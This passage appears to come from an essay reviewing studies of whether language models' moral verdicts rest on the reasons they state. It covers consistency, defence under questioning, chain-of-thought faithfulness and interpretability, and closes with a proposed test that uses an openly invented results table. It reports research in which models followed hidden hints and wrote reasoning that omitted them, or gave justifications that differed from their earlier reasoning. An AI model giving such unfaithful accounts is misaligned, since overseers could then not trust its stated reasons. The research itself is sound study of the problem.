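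A swing of 99 points is weaker evidence against the idea that such models follow moral reasons than it seems, because Libert and colleagues deliberately chose dilemmas in which both acts were defensible. When the reasons are evenly balanced, something trivial may determine the choice. GPT-5.4's results on the privacy question fit this reading. Its answers were unstable when the case was ambiguous, but once extra facts settled the matter, it chose correctly almost every time in all five wordings. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, favored disclosing the information so strongly that it got only about 72% of the clear cases right, and it sometimes still chose disclosure after the legal team had said that the internal documents contained errors.

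The models also responded to some considerations that ought to matter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the more expensive plan in 96% of runs when the extra cost was insignificant, and in 2% when it was half the customer's monthly pension. Libert and colleagues leave open whether the models lack a settled way of deciding or have one that changes in wording disrupt.

Even a perfect score would not prove competence in the sense Haas and colleagues give it. A care robot that always called the doctor would be perfectly stable and decisive, but it would be wrong in half of the clear cases and so score 0 overall. If its maker added the exception "unless the doctor has said not to call", it might score 1 without considering whether the woman understood her decision. Libert and colleagues present their conditions as a minimum and warn that training models to meet them could encourage such rigid rules.

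### Defending a verdict

The second paper, *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026), tests whether a model can defend its reasons. Nine models answered 200 ambiguous dilemmas. For each answer, a judge model identified the type of argument, such as an argument from consequences or from an established rule, and gave the answering model the standard questions for that type. A model that argued from consequences, for instance, might have to say how likely they were. Two judge models then scored the replies for whether the claims were acceptable, relevant, and sufficient to support the conclusion.

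Seven of the nine models failed on some point in fewer than 13% of their defences, while Llama 3.3 did so in 51% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 55%. The models usually failed by qualifying a claim once someone had questioned it, and rarely by contradicting themselves. Qualifying a claim is not always a fault. A doctor who admits that her advice depends on a patient's prognosis may be reasoning better than one who denies it.

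Henselmans and colleagues conclude that, for these dilemmas, the strong form of the facsimile hypothesis is false, because the models' arguments did not collapse when challenged. That seems right if a facsimile is something that collapses under questioning. But a capable model might defend almost any verdict, as the people in the Swedish park defended opinions they had never held. Henselmans and colleagues observe that the same nine models failed the coherence conditions, so being able to defend a verdict doesn't make a model able to keep its verdicts consistent.

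The researchers also compared each model's reasoning before the verdict with the justification it gave afterwards, which bears more directly on the question. The two used different types of argument in 20% to 42% of the dilemmas, depending on the model. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the earlier reasoning and 16% of the later justifications, so someone who read only the justifications would overestimate how much consequences figured in the reasoning. Some of this difference may be due to the single model that classified all the arguments. The researchers had only summaries of Claude's and Gemini's reasoning, and they could not include GPT-5.4's because it was encrypted.

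### What a chain of thought reveals

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its answer. Developers do not usually train it to be a record of how the model decided. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) explains that the makers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero rewarded correct answers in the right format and ignored the content of the reasoning. Such training favours any text that helps to produce correct answers, whether or not the text is a valid argument for them.

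Researchers have often found that models' stated reasons omit something that influenced their answers. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which the question contained a hint about the answer. Models frequently followed the hint and wrote a chain of thought that didn't mention it. A 2026 study found that models may also keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. But some researchers found that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. For example, a model that cannot do a long calculation in one step has to use the steps it writes down. A verdict about a refused medicine may not need any written steps, so this finding gives less assurance about the reasons models state for moral verdicts.

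Researchers can also alter the chain of thought. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. The paper reports that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. *RFEval* (2026) requires that the reasoning and the answer take a consistent position, and that replacing the reasoning with an argument for a different conclusion affect the answer. Reasoning that supports the woman's refusal but ends in a call to the doctor fails the first requirement.

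*MoReBench* (2025), the collection of dilemmas discussed earlier, includes a moral version of this experiment. Experts wrote arguments for both possible acts in 30 cases, and the researchers inserted these into the reasoning of three models. Arguments for the opposite act could change what a model chose, and the researchers concluded that chains of thought are "moderately faithful" in moral cases. The experiment shows that inserted text can influence the verdict. It is weaker evidence about reasoning the model writes itself, because that reasoning may only argue for an act the model was already going to choose.

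More deliberation does not seem to make verdicts steadier. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models that reason at length and found that their verdicts still depended substantially on how the researchers asked for them. One of the four, QwQ-32B, repeatedly interrupted its reasoning with "but wait", yet superficial changes to a case reversed 26.9% of its verdicts, compared with 12.9% to 21.2% for other models. *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the morals of fables. The best ones contradicted their own answers in roughly 20% of cases when the question framed the choice differently, and models built for reasoning did not solve the problem.

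A stated reason can still be true when deleting it would not change the verdict. A model might respond to the woman's understanding before it writes a word, then correctly report that her understanding decided the matter. The experienced nurse who explains her worry afterwards may be in the same position. So researchers need to ask separately whether the written reasoning influenced the verdict and whether the consideration it mentions did. A true report can also reveal a bad reason, as *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) notes when it separates faithful reasoning from valid reasoning. For example, a model that accepts the woman's refusal because she asked politely, and says so, explains its verdict faithfully but has a poor moral reason for it.

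### Looking inside

Researchers can sometimes find where a network represents a fact and change that representation. Freire and colleagues describe a network that learned only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, and altering this representation changed the network's behaviour. Testing the effect of an alteration matters because information that researchers can read from a network's internal states may play no part in its answers.

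In a similar experiment on the case of the refused medicine, researchers would look for an internal state that tracks whether the woman understands her decision. They would then change that state without changing the text and see whether the verdict changed. It is hard to know what such a state represents. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model completing the sentence "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". All 14 models it examined have components whose output shifts the moral answer when copied from one version of a sentence to another. But such a component might respond to the moral content, to evaluation of any kind, or only to the word "morally". The study therefore compares sentences that contain the word with otherwise identical ones that don't.

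The largest of those models has about 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and all are much smaller than the leading systems. Henselmans and colleagues judge that this kind of work can identify causal links in smaller models but cannot yet confirm that a verdict rests on morally important considerations. Even finding a component that responded only to moral content would not show which consideration decided a particular case.

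### A test with one refused medicine

Suppose a model advises accepting the woman's refusal of her heart drug and gives as its reason that she can make the decision herself. To test this explanation, researchers would write two versions of the case. In one, she can say what the drug is for and what may happen without it. In the other, she believes she has no heart condition and cannot follow the doctor's explanation. The drug, the danger, her age and her manner stay the same. The researchers would then reword both versions without changing any facts and run each text 100 times. The table shows invented results for four models that all cite her ability to decide, as the percentage of runs in which each model advises accepting her refusal.

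| Model | Able to decide, first wording | Able to decide, second wording | Unable to decide, first wording | Unable to decide, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 94 | 7 | 5 |
| B | 95 | 96 | 94 | 95 |
| C | 90 | 15 | 85 | 10 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 45 | 20 |

Model A's results support its explanation. Her ability to decide changes the rate by 89 points under both wordings, and the wording changes it by only 2. Model B's results count against its explanation, because it would have given the same advice if she had been unable to decide. Model C responds mostly to the wording, which changes the rate by 75 points, while her ability changes it by 5. Model D is harder to judge. Her ability matters more than the wording, but the wording still matters a good deal, so the explanation is true but incomplete. The results of Libert and colleagues suggest that many real models would look like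 D in hard cases.

Model A could still be responding to a word that tends to accompany inability, such as "confused". Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, found a related problem with fairness. When a model had to infer someone's demographic group instead of being told it, its rate of harmful decisions rose by 4.4 percentage points, and the rise persisted when it inferred the group correctly. The researchers should therefore include a version in which the model has to infer the woman's state of mind from what she says. They should also include one in which her sister is confused and she is not, because a model that then advises overriding the woman's refusal has responded to the word.

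MedEthEx would pass the basic test easily, but only because people had programmed it to treat autonomy as important. A language model that passed would have to find the consideration in the text and give it the right weight without instructions to look for it, which is much closer to what critics have said machines cannot do.

One case is not enough, because a model might have learned about mental capacity and little else. Researchers would need to repeat the test with many considerations, in new cases where the usual verdict is wrong. They could also show people a model's explanations in some cases and ask them to predict its verdicts in others. If the explanations state what determines the model's verdicts, people who have read them should predict much better than people who have seen only the verdicts. Changing the internal state that tracks a consideration should also change both the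 verdict and the reason the model gives. If all three tests gave these results, it would be unreasonable to keep denying that the stated reasons help produce the verdicts. If people predicted no better with the explanations than without them, and verdicts stayed the same when the cited facts changed, the explanations would be a facsimile, however well the model defended them.

A positive result would show that the model's verdicts depend on the considerations it cites. It would not show that the model is conscious, because the test measures only which information affects which output, not whether the model feels anything.
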